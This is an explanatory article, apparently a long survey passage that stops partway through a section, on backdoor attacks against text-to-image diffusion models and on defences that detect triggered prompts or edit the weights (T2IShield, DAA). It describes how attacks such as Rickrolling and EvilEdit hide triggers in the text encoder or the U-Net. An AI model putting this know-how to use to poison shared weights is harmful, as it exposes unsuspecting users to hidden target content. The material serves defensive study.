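# Detecting versus removing backdoors in text-to-image diffusion models

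## How text-to-image models are backdoored and where a defender can act

A text-to-image diffusion model is a system of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is widely used, and anyone can download its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Many people retrain it on their own pictures or replace one of its components, then upload the result for strangers to use.

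A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a model's weights that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In a text-to-image model, the trigger may be a character, a word, a phrase or a sentence structure. The model generates an ordinary picture from a prompt without the trigger (a benign prompt), but a prompt with the trigger (a triggered prompt) makes it generate the attacker's chosen target, such as another object, a patch of pixels or a different style. Some defences detect the triggered prompt or the poisoned model, and others change the weights so that the trigger stops working. Most defences act at or near the point where the text begins to guide the image.

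### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion has three parts, following the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors; Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. A U-Net removes noise from latents. Compressing images saves computation. Rombach and colleagues note that the strongest diffusion models working directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days to train.

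In training, the U-Net receives a latent mixed with random noise ε, together with the step number t (which indicates how much noise the mixture contains) and the vectors c of the caption. Its task is to predict the noise. Training lowers the average of

‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖²

where z_t is the noisy latent and ε_θ is the U-Net's prediction. To make a new picture, the process runs backwards. It starts from pure noise; the U-Net predicts the noise, the sampler takes part of it away, and the cycle repeats, often some 50 times, before the autoencoder expands the last latent into an image.

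At each step the sampler in fact combines two predictions, one made with the prompt and one made with an empty prompt:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅))

The guidance scale s is at least 1, and a larger value makes the image follow the text more closely. The prompt, including any textual trigger, contributes only through the difference inside the brackets.

The text vectors enter the U-Net through cross-attention. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) uses the example prompt "my new bicycle". If we assume that each word is one token, the unit of text that the encoder handles, and ignore the padding that CLIP's encoder adds to bring every prompt to a fixed length, the encoder produces three vectors, one for each word. Because the encoder reads the prompt as a sequence, a word's vector can depend on its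 neighbours as well as on the word itself, so a trigger in one place can alter the vectors of other words.

The U-Net, for its part, holds a vector for each position on its grid. Learned matrices project the two sets of vectors into queries, keys and values. The queries Q come from the image, Q = W_Q·φ(z_t), where φ(z_t) stands for the U-Net's features at that moment. The keys K and the values V come from the text, K = W_K·τ(y) and V = W_V·τ(y), where τ(y) stands for the encoded prompt. The layer then computes

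Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of image position and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax then turns the scores at each position into positive weights that add up to 1.

For example, one position in the middle of the grid might have scaled scores of 0 for "my", 1 for "new" and 3 for "bicycle". The softmax raises e to each score, giving 1, 2.72 and 20.09, then divides each result by their total to get weights of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The output at that position is the weighted average of the three value vectors, so most of it comes from the vector for "bicycle". A position in the background would have different scores and would therefore weight the words differently.

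A token's cross-attention map shows its weight at every position, as a small greyscale picture of where in the image the word has influence. Hertz and colleagues found that, in Google's Imagen model, positions showing a bear put their weight on the word "bear". Copying the maps from one generation into another also carried over the layout of the first image, which is good evidence that the maps help to produce the image.

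However, an odd-looking map is only weak evidence of a backdoor. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) cautions that the maps are not ground-truth outlines of objects, though they help show how the text's influence is spread over the picture. The maps also change from step to step. In the samples that *D-Fusion* (2025) shows, the early maps locate objects poorly, the middle ones mark them precisely, and the late ones focus on details such as a cat's face. Hertz and colleagues, however, observed that the early steps already fix the structure of the image. Both can be true if the composition settles while the maps are still blurred, but a detector will get different evidence depending on the step at which it reads the maps. Even in a healthy model, words that name no object, such as "my" and "new", have maps without an obvious meaning.

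### What the attacker controls and what the user knows

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, treat a backdoor as a special case of data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training so that a chosen trigger activates a hidden behaviour when the model is in use. They distinguish it from an adversarial example, which is an input crafted against a model that has already been trained. A defender can in principle remove a backdoor because it was added to the weights, whereas an adversarial prompt exploits a model that nobody has tampered with. Tying the definition to training is a little too narrow, because one of the attacks described below edits the weights directly without any training, but all of the attacks put the hidden behaviour in the weights.

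An attacker wants the trigger to produce the target reliably and benign prompts to keep producing good pictures. The second aim makes the most natural check, trying the model out, ineffective. A user can enter a hundred ordinary prompts, get ordinary pictures, and learn almost nothing about how the model responds to a prompt that contains the trigger.

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, distinguish three levels of backdoor target: a fixed patch of pixels in the image, one object in place of another (a cat where the prompt asked for a dog), and a change of style across the whole picture. Struppek and colleagues separate targets that replace the entire scene from targets that only add an attribute to it. A defender cannot check every picture that a text-to-image model might have been altered to draw,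 whereas a poisoned image classifier has a limited set of labels to check.

In most of this research, the victim downloads weights from an open repository such as Hugging Face. Struppek and colleagues point out that many such users rely on online tutorials and ready-made code. An attacker can poison a copy of a clean model and share it, perhaps at an address one character different from the genuine one. Zhai and colleagues add a second case, in which the victim pays an outside firm or an untrustworthy cloud service to train the model. In both cases, the attacker controls the weights until delivery and does not know which prompts the victim will enter afterwards.

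Some victims train the model further on their own data, which could weaken a backdoor. Struppek and colleagues observe that people seldom do this with a text encoder. A backdoor there is therefore less likely to be weakened this way.

The trigger may be supplied by the attacker, who wants to get forbidden content past a filter that checks only the prompt, or by an unsuspecting user. Struppek and colleagues mention that tools for improving prompts could insert a trigger into a user's prompt. If the trigger is an everyday phrase, users will eventually type it themselves.

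What a defender can do depends on their access to the model. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes a defender who can read and change a downloaded model's weights but does not know whether the model has a backdoor. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who can read the weights and intermediate values but leaves the weights unchanged. This defender knows nothing about the trigger, the target or the training data, and has only a small set of benign prompts for reference. Both assumptions fit a person or company running open weights on its own machines, but not a customer who uses the model through someone else's website and has access only to prompts and images.

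### Five attacks that serve as tests

Li and colleagues test detectors against five attacks that differ in the part they alter and in the form of the trigger.

- Rickrolling, from Struppek and colleagues, alters only the text encoder. Its typical trigger is a look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one, though emojis and whole words can also serve.
- VillanDiffusion, from Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, leaves the text encoder as it was and alters the U-Net through a LoRA, a small add-on file of extra weights of the kind that hobbyists share to give a model a new style. The trigger is a word; in one example that Wang and colleagues examine it is "latte".
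- BadT2I, from Zhai and colleagues, alters the U-Net by means of poisoned training data. The trigger is a piece of text inserted into the prompt.
- EvilEdit, from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, rewrites projection matrices in the U-Net's cross-attention layers, which amounts to 2.2% of the model's parameters. The trigger is a phrase, for instance "beautiful cat" where a benign prompt would just have "cat".
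- IBA, which Li and colleagues treat as the stealthy case among the five, alters the text encoder. Its trigger is the syntactic structure of the sentence, so no single word gives it away.

Rickrolling and IBA corrupt τ(y), the encoded prompt in the attention formula, so the U-Net receives a false description and draws it as it would any other. EvilEdit acts one stage later, changing the matrices that project vectors into the attention layer. BadT2I and VillanDiffusion leave the encoded prompt intact but change how the U-Net responds to it.

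If only the text encoder is corrupt and the user knows which public encoder it was derived from, restoring the original should remove the backdoor. This does nothing against a poisoned U-Net, and it isn't an option for users who downloaded a custom encoder because it differed from the original.

The trigger's form also affects how easily a defender can detect it. A program that checks character codes can spot a Cyrillic letter in an English prompt, but it can't detect a trigger made of ordinary words, such as "beautiful cat", or one that consists only of unusual grammar. Defences perform unevenly across the five attacks, and a defence's success against one is weak evidence that it will work against the others.

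### Where a defender can act

An older line of defence looked for triggers in the input noise. Some diffusion models take no prompt and turn random noise into, say, a face, and a backdoor in such a model hides its trigger in the noise. A detector called DisDet compares the incoming noise with the bell-curve distribution it should follow, and it caught nearly all triggered inputs of that kind. Wang and colleagues explain that it fails on text-to-image models because the trigger is in the words and the noise is normal. They add that any token may carry the trigger and that the corruption may be in either the text encoder or the U-Net, so a defender cannot know in advance where to search.

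Input-level detection happens at run time. The detector checks whether each incoming prompt is triggered, and the operator can refuse those it flags. Some detectors use the U-Net's attention or other internal values, while others compare only the finished images. Detection doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor remains. The detector has to run for as long as the model is in service, and any triggered prompt it misses can still produce the target.

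Model-level detection runs once, normally before deployment, and classifies the whole model as backdoored or not without changing its weights. This is difficult because the defender may never have seen a triggered prompt and must look for signs of a trigger among all the text strings that could be one. Li and colleagues name this large trigger space as one of the main obstacles to model-level detection.

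Removal changes a trained model's weights so that the trigger no longer produces the target. A defender can do it before deployment or later, after an alarm. Successful removal adds no further work for each prompt, but the defender must be allowed to alter the model, and the change may degrade images unrelated to the backdoor. Li and colleagues use "model-level" for both detection and repair. The two should be kept separate because a bad repair can ruin the model, whereas detection leaves it unchanged even when the verdict is wrong.

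A defender can also act earlier, during training, by filtering the data or using a training method that resists poisoning. This requires the training set and the resources to train on it again, so it is not an option for someone who only downloads the finished weights.

These defences can support one another. A flagged prompt is an example of the trigger in use, and a defender who can identify the trigger word in it has a specific target to remove.

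### How to read the scores

Studies of detection and studies of removal report different numbers, and it is easy to be misled by either. Imagine a detector that receives 1,000 prompts, half of them triggered. (Li and colleagues use the same balance in their tests; the results below are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Benign prompts | 100 | 400 | 500 |

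Recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags, here 450 of 500, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are triggered, here 450 of 550, or 82%. The F1 score, which Wang and colleagues report for T2IShield, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 86% here. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the detector wrongly flags, here 100 of 500, or 20%. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that it classifies correctly, here 850 of 1,000, or 85%, compared with 50% for random guessing on a balanced test like this one.

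Two of these figures, precision and F1, depend heavily on the mix of prompts. If the same detector were used on a public service where 100 of every 100,000 prompts are triggered, it would still catch 90 of them, but it would also flag a fifth of the 99,900 benign prompts, producing 19,980 false alarms. Precision would fall from 82% to less than 0.5%, and F1 would fall with it. The false positive rate is therefore a better first check than F1 when deciding whether to deploy a detector.

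All the figures so far also depend on a threshold. Most detectors give each prompt a suspicion score, and someone has to decide how high a score raises an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that choice, which is why Li and colleagues make it their main measure. It is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random benign one. If three triggered prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and three benign ones score 8, 3 and 2, the triggered prompt scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 78%.

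An AUROC of 50% is chance. A value far below that means that the detector tends to give benign prompts higher suspicion scores than triggered ones, so it does worse than chance for a defender who does not know to reverse the scores. A high AUROC does not guarantee good decisions either. The scores may separate the two groups well, but a defender who has only benign prompts for calibration can easily set the threshold in the wrong place.

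Removal needs a different measure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target. If 480 of 500 triggered prompts produce the target before the repair and 15 do afterwards, the ASR has fallen from 96% to 3%. A person or program has to judge whether each image shows the target, which is fairly simple for a fixed patch of pixels but much harder for a style. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a success rate could describe such behaviour well, and instead measured how similar the trigger makes the encoder's outputs for different prompts.

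A removal method can also easily achieve a low ASR by ruining the model, since a model that generates only grey images never generates the target. Studies of removal therefore need to measure image quality on benign prompts as well. A common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, with lower values being better.

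## T2IShield: detecting the prompt, finding the trigger, editing the model

T2IShield combines detection with removal. It screens each prompt while the model generates the image, searches suspicious prompts for the word that contains the trigger, and then edits the model's weights so that this word no longer activates the backdoor. Wang and colleagues believed it was the first method that could detect triggered prompts in text-to-image models, and later studies use it as a baseline. They tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.4 against two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion.

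### The assimilation phenomenon

Wang and colleagues illustrate their main observation with the prompt "blonde man with glasses near beach". When the prompt is benign, each word's cross-attention map follows its meaning, so the maps for "glasses" and "beach" look different. When they add a trigger, either a look-alike letter planted by Rickrolling or the word "latte" planted by VillanDiffusion, the other tokens' maps take on much the same shape as the trigger's. They call this the assimilation phenomenon.

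T2IShield's explanation is that a trigger can produce a fixed target only by suppressing the rest of the prompt. The paper offers this as an intuition and runs no experiment to isolate the cause, but it is consistent with how the attacks work. A Rickrolling encoder, for example, gives the U-Net a false description, so the vector for "glasses" carries little information about glasses.

If the explanation is right, the phenomenon should weaken when the backdoor leaves most of the picture unchanged. Results in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) support this. T2IShield's two detectors scored above 93% when a backdoor replaced the whole image or the whole prompt, and below 16% when it mainly changed the style. If a backdoor only turns a picture of a man on a beach into an oil painting, the model still has to put the man and the beach in different places.

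The effect is stronger with Rickrolling than with VillanDiffusion, the two attacks in the original tests. Rickrolling makes the words' maps match in both shape and intensity. With VillanDiffusion, the shapes match but the intensity varies from word to word, so the maps look more like those of a benign prompt.

### The norm detector

Both detectors start by averaging the cross-attention maps for each token i over all 50 denoising steps to get a single map, M⁽ⁱ⁾. This is simple, but it discards any information about when during denoising the patterns in the maps formed.

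Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation, or the norm detector for short, measures how far the tokens' maps lie from their own average:

F = (1/L) Σᵢ √( Σₓ Σᵧ (M⁽ⁱ⁾(x, y) − M̄(x, y))² )

L is the number of tokens, x and y index the grid positions, and M̄ is the mean of the L maps. The expression under the root is the sum of the squared differences between one token's map and the mean map. Its square root is the Frobenius norm, the ordinary length of a vector applied to a grid of numbers. A low F means the maps are alike, so T2IShield flags a prompt when F is below 2.5.

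The invented maps below cover three words and only four positions (upper left, upper right, lower left, lower right). The rest of the weight at each position belongs to tokens not shown.

| Word | Benign prompt | Triggered, similar strengths | Triggered, unequal strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| glasses | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.06, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
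| beach | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.54, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 |
| **F** | **0.56** | **0.07** | **0.18** |

In the benign column, the mean map is 0.3 at every position. The map for "man" differs from it by 0.4 at one position and by 0.2 at the other three, so its distance is √(0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.53. The distance is also 0.53 for "glasses" and 0.63 for "beach", so the average is 0.56. Real maps have many more positions, and the sum grows with the number of positions, so the threshold of 2.5 does not apply to these toy scores.

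The last column shows a weakness of this detector, which is that F cannot distinguish a difference in shape from a difference in strength. The three maps have exactly the same shape, with the upper left three times as strong as every other position, but F is nearly three times as high as in the column where the strengths are similar. VillanDiffusion resembles the last column, so its prompts should score closer to benign ones, and they do. When Wang and colleagues plotted the scores of 3,000 triggered prompts, they saw two separate humps. The Rickrolling hump was further from the benign scores, while the VillanDiffusion hump was nearer and overlapped heavily with them.

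T2IShield describes its norm detector as needing no training. The detector has no learned weights, but T2IShield sets the threshold of 2.5 by comparing triggered prompts from these two attacks with benign ones. A defender with only benign prompts could not choose the threshold this way.

### The covariance detector

Covariance Discriminant Analysis, or the covariance detector, keeps more of the maps' structure. It first flattens each token's map into a long list of numbers. Most of these are close to zero, so it uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the maps vary most. It then describes each token's map by a short vector Sᵢ, which gives the map's position along 20 of these directions.

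The detector then computes the covariance matrix of these vectors:

C = (1/(L − 1)) Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Sᵢ − S̄)ᵀ

where S̄ is the mean of the vectors. Each entry of C records how strongly two of the 20 features rise and fall together from one token's map to the next. C has 20 rows and 20 columns however long the prompt is, so the detector can compare a prompt of eight tokens with one of sixty.

When the toy maps share one shape and differ only in strength, all their variation lies along a single direction. The benign maps vary along more than one, because "man", "glasses" and "beach" are strong in different places. A covariance matrix preserves this difference, whereas F reduces the maps to one number. This is probably why the covariance detector works better on VillanDiffusion.

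Covariance matrices are awkward to classify directly. Subtracting one from another can produce a matrix with negative variances, which is not a covariance matrix at all. The standard remedy is to take the matrix logarithm. The detector decomposes C into UΣUᵀ, where U holds the directions of variation and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the variance along each, and computes

log(C) = U log(Σ) Uᵀ

The results are ordinary symmetric matrices, which a simple linear classifier can take as input. A prompt of 20 tokens or fewer cannot vary in 20 independent directions, so some variances in Σ are zero and have no logarithm. An implementation has to raise them slightly above zero, a step the published formulas leave out.

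The last step, linear discriminant analysis, projects prompts onto a line chosen to keep the benign and triggered groups far apart and each group compact. Wang and colleagues trained it on 3,000 benign prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, and 3,000 triggered prompts covering eight triggers. The detector classifies a new prompt by which side of a threshold on that line it falls on.

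### How well the detectors work

The test set contained another 3,000 benign prompts and 3,000 triggered ones. The eight triggers and the targets were new, so the detectors could not succeed by recognising particular trigger words, but the test used the same two attacks.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also fitted each detector on one attack and tested it on the other. The table gives precision, recall and F1 as percentages, in that order. The rows marked "both" are the main results.

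| Detector | Fitted on | Tested on Rickrolling | Tested on VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | both | 92.5 / 97.8 / 95.0 | 66.1 / 95.8 / 78.0 |
| Norm | Rickrolling | 99.7 / 93.8 / 96.7 | 86.4 / 71.0 / 77.5 |
| Norm | VillanDiffusion | 91.4 / 98.3 / 94.7 | 63.3 / 98.2 / 76.9 |
| Covariance | both | 96.6 / 85.8 / 90.8 | 80.2 / 95.0 / 86.9 |
| Covariance | Rickrolling | 96.1 / 88.5 / 93.0 | 75.9 / 83.8 / 79.0 |
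| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 98.9 / 67.6 / 79.7 | 74.9 / 90.0 / 81.5 |

The norm detector averages an F1 of 86.5% over the two attacks, and the covariance detector averages 88.9%. The covariance detector scores 8.9 points higher than the norm detector on VillanDiffusion but 4.2 points lower on Rickrolling, where it misses about one triggered prompt in seven.

The averages hide the detectors' lower precision on VillanDiffusion. The whole test set held equal numbers of benign and triggered prompts. If the same was true for each attack, the norm detector's precision of 66.1% and recall of 95.8% on VillanDiffusion mean that it flagged about 49% of the benign prompts. The same calculation gives 23% for the covariance detector on VillanDiffusion, and 8% and 3% for the two detectors on Rickrolling. An operator who refused every flagged prompt would turn away many ordinary users, especially in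 real traffic, where triggers are rare and most prompts are benign.

Wang and colleagues call the cross-training results promising. The norm detector's F1 on VillanDiffusion is 78.0% when fitted on both attacks and 77.5% when fitted only on Rickrolling. But the detector fitted only on Rickrolling has a stricter threshold. It misses 29% of VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts instead of 4%, and raises far fewer false alarms. These differences happen to cancel in F1, which makes the transfer look smoother than it was.

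The covariance detector relies more on its training data than the cruder measure does, so narrow data harm its performance more. When fitted only on VillanDiffusion, it misses almost a third of the Rickrolling prompts. Learned classifiers commonly have this weakness, and a defender facing an unknown attack might reasonably prefer the cruder measure.

Both versions of the test are limited because both attacks produce assimilation. Fitting the detectors on one attack and testing them on the other shows only that they transfer between attacks that leave the same sign. An attack that leaves the maps distinct would escape both detectors, and *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores below 8% for both on EvilEdit.

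### Searching the prompt for the trigger

Once a detector has flagged a prompt, T2IShield uses binary search to find the trigger word. It repeatedly halves the text and keeps the half that still produces the suspicious picture. This assumes that half a prompt produces the target image if and only if it contains the trigger.

In the eight-word prompt "blonde man with glasses near the beach latte", for example, the trigger is "latte". The full prompt has already produced the attacker's target image, and the search compares each new image with it.

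1. It generates a picture from "blonde man with glasses". This shows a man and does not resemble the target, so the search tries "near the beach latte", which produces the target again.
2. It splits that half. "Near the" gives an unrelated picture, and "beach latte" gives the target.
3. It tries "beach", which fails, and then "latte", which succeeds. Only one word is left, so the search returns "latte" as the trigger.

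This took six pictures. If the trigger had been the first word, three would have been enough, because the search tests the second half of the text only if the first half fails. The advantage over testing every word separately grows with the length of the prompt. A 64-word prompt needs at most 12 pictures instead of 64.

If neither half produces an image close enough to the original, the search stops and labels the prompt a false alarm, so the localiser also filters out mistakes by the detector. This should happen quickly for most benign prompts, since "blonde man with glasses" and "near the beach" each produce only part of the scene.

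The comparison needs a measure of similarity between images. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 benign prompts. CLIP did better at every threshold they tested. At its best threshold, 0.85, the localisation F1 was 86.4%. They suggest CLIP did better because Stable Diffusion's text encoder also comes from CLIP.

The halving assumption suits a backdoor whose trigger is a single word or character and which replaces the whole picture, but it suits other backdoors less well. EvilEdit's trigger "beautiful cat" stops working if the prompt is split between the two words, and a trigger based on sentence structure may not work in half a sentence. In either case, both halves can produce harmless pictures, and the search will then clear a prompt that the detector had correctly flagged. If a backdoor changes only the style,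 half the prompt may still trigger it but describe a different scene, so the similarity could drop below the threshold even though the trigger is present.

The search can also wrongly find a trigger in a benign prompt. If one noun dominates the picture, as "beach" might in a long description of a beach, the image from the half of the prompt containing that noun could look similar enough to the full prompt's image to keep the search going. The search would then end by identifying a harmless word as the trigger.

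T2IShield's localisation did somewhat better in a later test by other researchers than these objections suggest. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, used T2IShield as a baseline for their own localiser and counted how often T2IShield identified every trigger token in a triggered prompt. It did so for 89.2% of prompts with a special character as the trigger, 86.8% with a single token, 81.3% with several tokens and 73.8% with a whole sentence. The order is expected, but the last two figures are surprisingly high because Wang and colleagues set the search to stop at one token, so it could never return a whole phrase. The later test presumably allowed for longer triggers, but a real defender would not know what length to allow for.

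### Erasing the trigger with concept editors

After finding the trigger word, T2IShield changes the model's weights, treating the trigger as a concept to remove. It uses two existing concept-editing tools, both built for other purposes. Both edits are meant to make the model respond to the trigger as it would to an empty prompt, so that the other words can determine the picture.

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) is designed to update facts in the text encoder, for instance so that "The Prince of Wales" produces Prince William instead of Prince Charles. Each layer of the encoder contains a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. ReFACT treats the second weight matrix W of one such network as a lookup table, in which the vector that enters W is a key and the vector that W produces is its value. Replacing the value for one key should change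 one association without affecting the others.

ReFACT computes the key k\* by averaging the vectors that the phrase produces in several prompts. It has to search numerically for the new value v\*, because nobody knows in advance how a vector at this layer would represent Prince William. The search looks for a vector that would bring the encoder's summary of the phrase close to its summary of the target, and keep it away from the old meaning and from unrelated captions. The summary is the vector of the end-of-sequence token, the only token that can draw on all the others, because CLIP's encoder reads from left to right.

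ReFACT then updates the matrix in one step:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

In this formula, C is a table of statistics about typical keys, computed in advance from Wikipedia text. The new matrix maps k\* to v\* because multiplying it by k\* cancels the denominator of Λ, leaving Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*). For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k\*. The edit changes only 0.24% of the model's parameters. T2IShield uses the trigger as the phrase to edit and the empty prompt as the target.

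The other editor, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), comes from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, who used it to erase artists' styles, reduce bias and tone down offensive content. It leaves the text encoder as it is and edits the key and value matrices, W_K and W_V, in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. For each matrix it looks for the W that minimises

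Σ_{cᵢ∈E} ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ\*‖² + Σ_{cⱼ∈P} ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

E is the set of concepts to edit and P the set to preserve. The first sum pulls each edited concept towards its new output vᵢ\*, and the second penalises any change to the outputs of the preserved concepts. To neutralise a trigger, vᵢ\* is W_old c₀, where c₀ is the vector for the empty prompt. The problem has an exact solution, so UCE needs no training:

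W = (Σ vᵢ\*cᵢᵀ + Σ W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

with the sums over the edited and preserved concepts as before.

Wang and colleagues tested both editors on 16 triggers, with 100 triggered prompts for each. Before editing, the triggers produced the target in 97% of cases. ReFACT reduced this rate to 1%, and UCE reduced it to 20%. UCE's average is misleading because its results were close to all or nothing. It eliminated all eight Rickrolling triggers, but three of the VillanDiffusion triggers ("coffee", "kitty" and the invented word "mignneko") still succeeded every time.

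They also used CLIP to measure what ASR misses, which is how closely the edited model's picture for each prompt matches the picture that the same prompt gives without the trigger. The average similarity was 0.52 before editing. ReFACT raised it to 0.85, while UCE left it at 0.53. UCE usually stopped the attacker's picture from appearing, but the user got a corrupted image that was no closer to the request. ReFACT restored pictures better after Rickrolling, with similarities of about 0.90, than after VillanDiffusion, where they ranged from 0.71 to 0.86.

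Wang and colleagues think UCE struggles because triggers are usually meaningless tokens, which are easier to represent in the text encoder than in cross-attention. Their results only partly fit this explanation. UCE almost completely disabled "latte", but it had no effect on "coffee" or "kitty", even though both are ordinary words. Some other difference between these backdoors must also matter, but the tests do not identify it.

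ReFACT disables VillanDiffusion's trigger but doesn't remove the backdoor, which is in the U-Net's LoRA, because ReFACT edits only the text encoder. The edited encoder no longer passes on the signal to which the U-Net responds. If a user later restores the original text encoder, the trigger should work again. With a Rickrolling backdoor, ReFACT at least edits the component that the attacker corrupted, the text encoder.

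These tests also don't show how the repair affects images from prompts without the trigger, because both measures use triggered prompts. The best available evidence comes from ReFACT's own tests on clean models. Arad and colleagues found that general image quality did not suffer, with an FID of 12.7 before an edit and about 12.5 after. They also made 90 edits in sequence with almost the same success as single ones, which is encouraging for a model with several triggers. But some edits also changed related concepts that should have stayed the same. That is a bigger problem if the trigger is an ordinary word like "coffee" than if it is a Cyrillic letter.

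### What each stage costs

Wang and colleagues timed every stage on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card, averaging over 100 samples.

| Stage | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|
| Generating the picture | 14.031 |
| Norm detector | 0.009 |
| Covariance detector | 0.036 |
| Trigger search with CLIP | 39.365 |
| Trigger search with DINOv2 | 39.727 |
| Editing with ReFACT | 62.809 |
| Editing with UCE | 5.357 |

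Training the covariance detector took another 0.72 seconds. Detection adds at most 0.25% to the model's generation time. The detectors average the maps over all 50 steps, so they give a result only after the picture is finished. An operator can still withhold the picture, but only after using the compute to generate it.

The trigger search is far too slow to run on every prompt, so Wang and colleagues run it only on prompts the detector has flagged. False alarms reduce the time saved, because each one starts another search. The edit takes about a minute but is needed only once per trigger. For the first triggered prompt to go through the whole system, generation, covariance detection, the CLIP search and ReFACT together take just under two minutes.

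### What "99%" means for the whole system

The abstract of the T2IShield paper says that the method invalidates 99% of poisoned samples. This figure is based on a drop in attack success rate from 97% before the edit to 1% after it. It applies to triggers that have already been located, and Wang and colleagues supplied the triggers in the editing tests. A defender with a downloaded model first has to detect a poisoned prompt and find the trigger in it.

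A rough estimate for the whole chain multiplies three probabilities: that the detector flags a triggered prompt, that the search then finds the right trigger, and that the edit disables it. The covariance detector's recall, averaged over the two attacks, is 90.4%. The search has a published F1 of 86.4% but no published recall, so the F1 has to stand in for it. With 99% for the edit, the result is

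0.904 × 0.864 × 0.99 ≈ 0.77

So the system would detect, locate and disable the trigger for about 77% of triggered prompts. Using the norm detector, whose average recall is 96.8%, would raise this to 83% but cause more false alarms.

The search figure is the weakest, because an F1 of 86.4% is compatible with any recall from 76% (if precision was perfect) to 100% (if precision was 76%). That puts the estimate for the whole chain with the covariance detector between 68% and 89%. The estimate also assumes that the two attacks are equally common and that failures at different stages are independent. Assuming independence may make it too low, because a trigger that dominates the picture is probably easier both to detect and to locate. But the estimate may be too high for other attacks, since all the figures come from two that suit the method.

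The 77% applies to a single prompt, but an edit is permanent. If the same trigger keeps arriving, the system gets a new chance each time, and one success disables the trigger for everybody. With a 78% chance of detecting and locating it each time, three independent failures in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be that independent, because they depend partly on the trigger. The covariance detector's recall was 78% for one Rickrolling character and 93% for another, and the search will keep failing on a phrase it cannot handle.

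A mistaken edit is also permanent. If the detector wrongly flags a benign prompt and the search then picks an ordinary word such as "beach" as the trigger, the system will edit that word out of the model, and every later user who types it may get a picture without a beach. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen. Having a person check the word before each edit could prevent most such mistakes, and this should not take long because each trigger needs only one edit.

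## Later ways of screening or altering prompts: DAA, NaviT2I, UFID and PEPPER

T2IShield's detectors miss triggers that leave the words' attention maps distinct, and they can flag a prompt only after the model has finished generating the image. Later methods try to avoid one or both problems. DAA also uses attention maps, but tracks how they change over the first few denoising steps. NaviT2I hides the prompt's words one at a time and measures how strongly the U-Net responds. UFID compares finished images and doesn't need access to the model's internals. Textual perturbation and its successor PEPPER reword every prompt instead of screening it, to try to disrupt any trigger.

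### DAA: how fast attention moves

CLIP's text encoder adds an end-of-sequence token to each prompt, which serves as a summary of the text, as it does in ReFACT. This token has a cross-attention map like any other. Wang and colleagues, who also developed T2IShield, found that this map behaves differently when the prompt contains a trigger, and based Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA) on this difference.

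They first compared 1,500 benign prompts with 1,500 prompts containing a Rickrolling trigger. In the triggered prompts, the end-of-sequence map changed more slowly from step to step, relative to the other tokens' maps. They suggest that attention normally starts on the summary and moves to the important words as the picture takes shape, but that it spreads to the words more slowly in a backdoored model because the model has learned to produce one particular pattern. This explanation is an intuition, like their account of the assimilation phenomenon. They did test the choice of token. Averaged over five attacks, AUROC was 86% to 88% with the end-of-sequence token and 64% to 68% with the opening marker or with all tokens together.

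The simpler variant, DAA-I, treats each map independently. It measures how much token i's map M changes between one step and the next:

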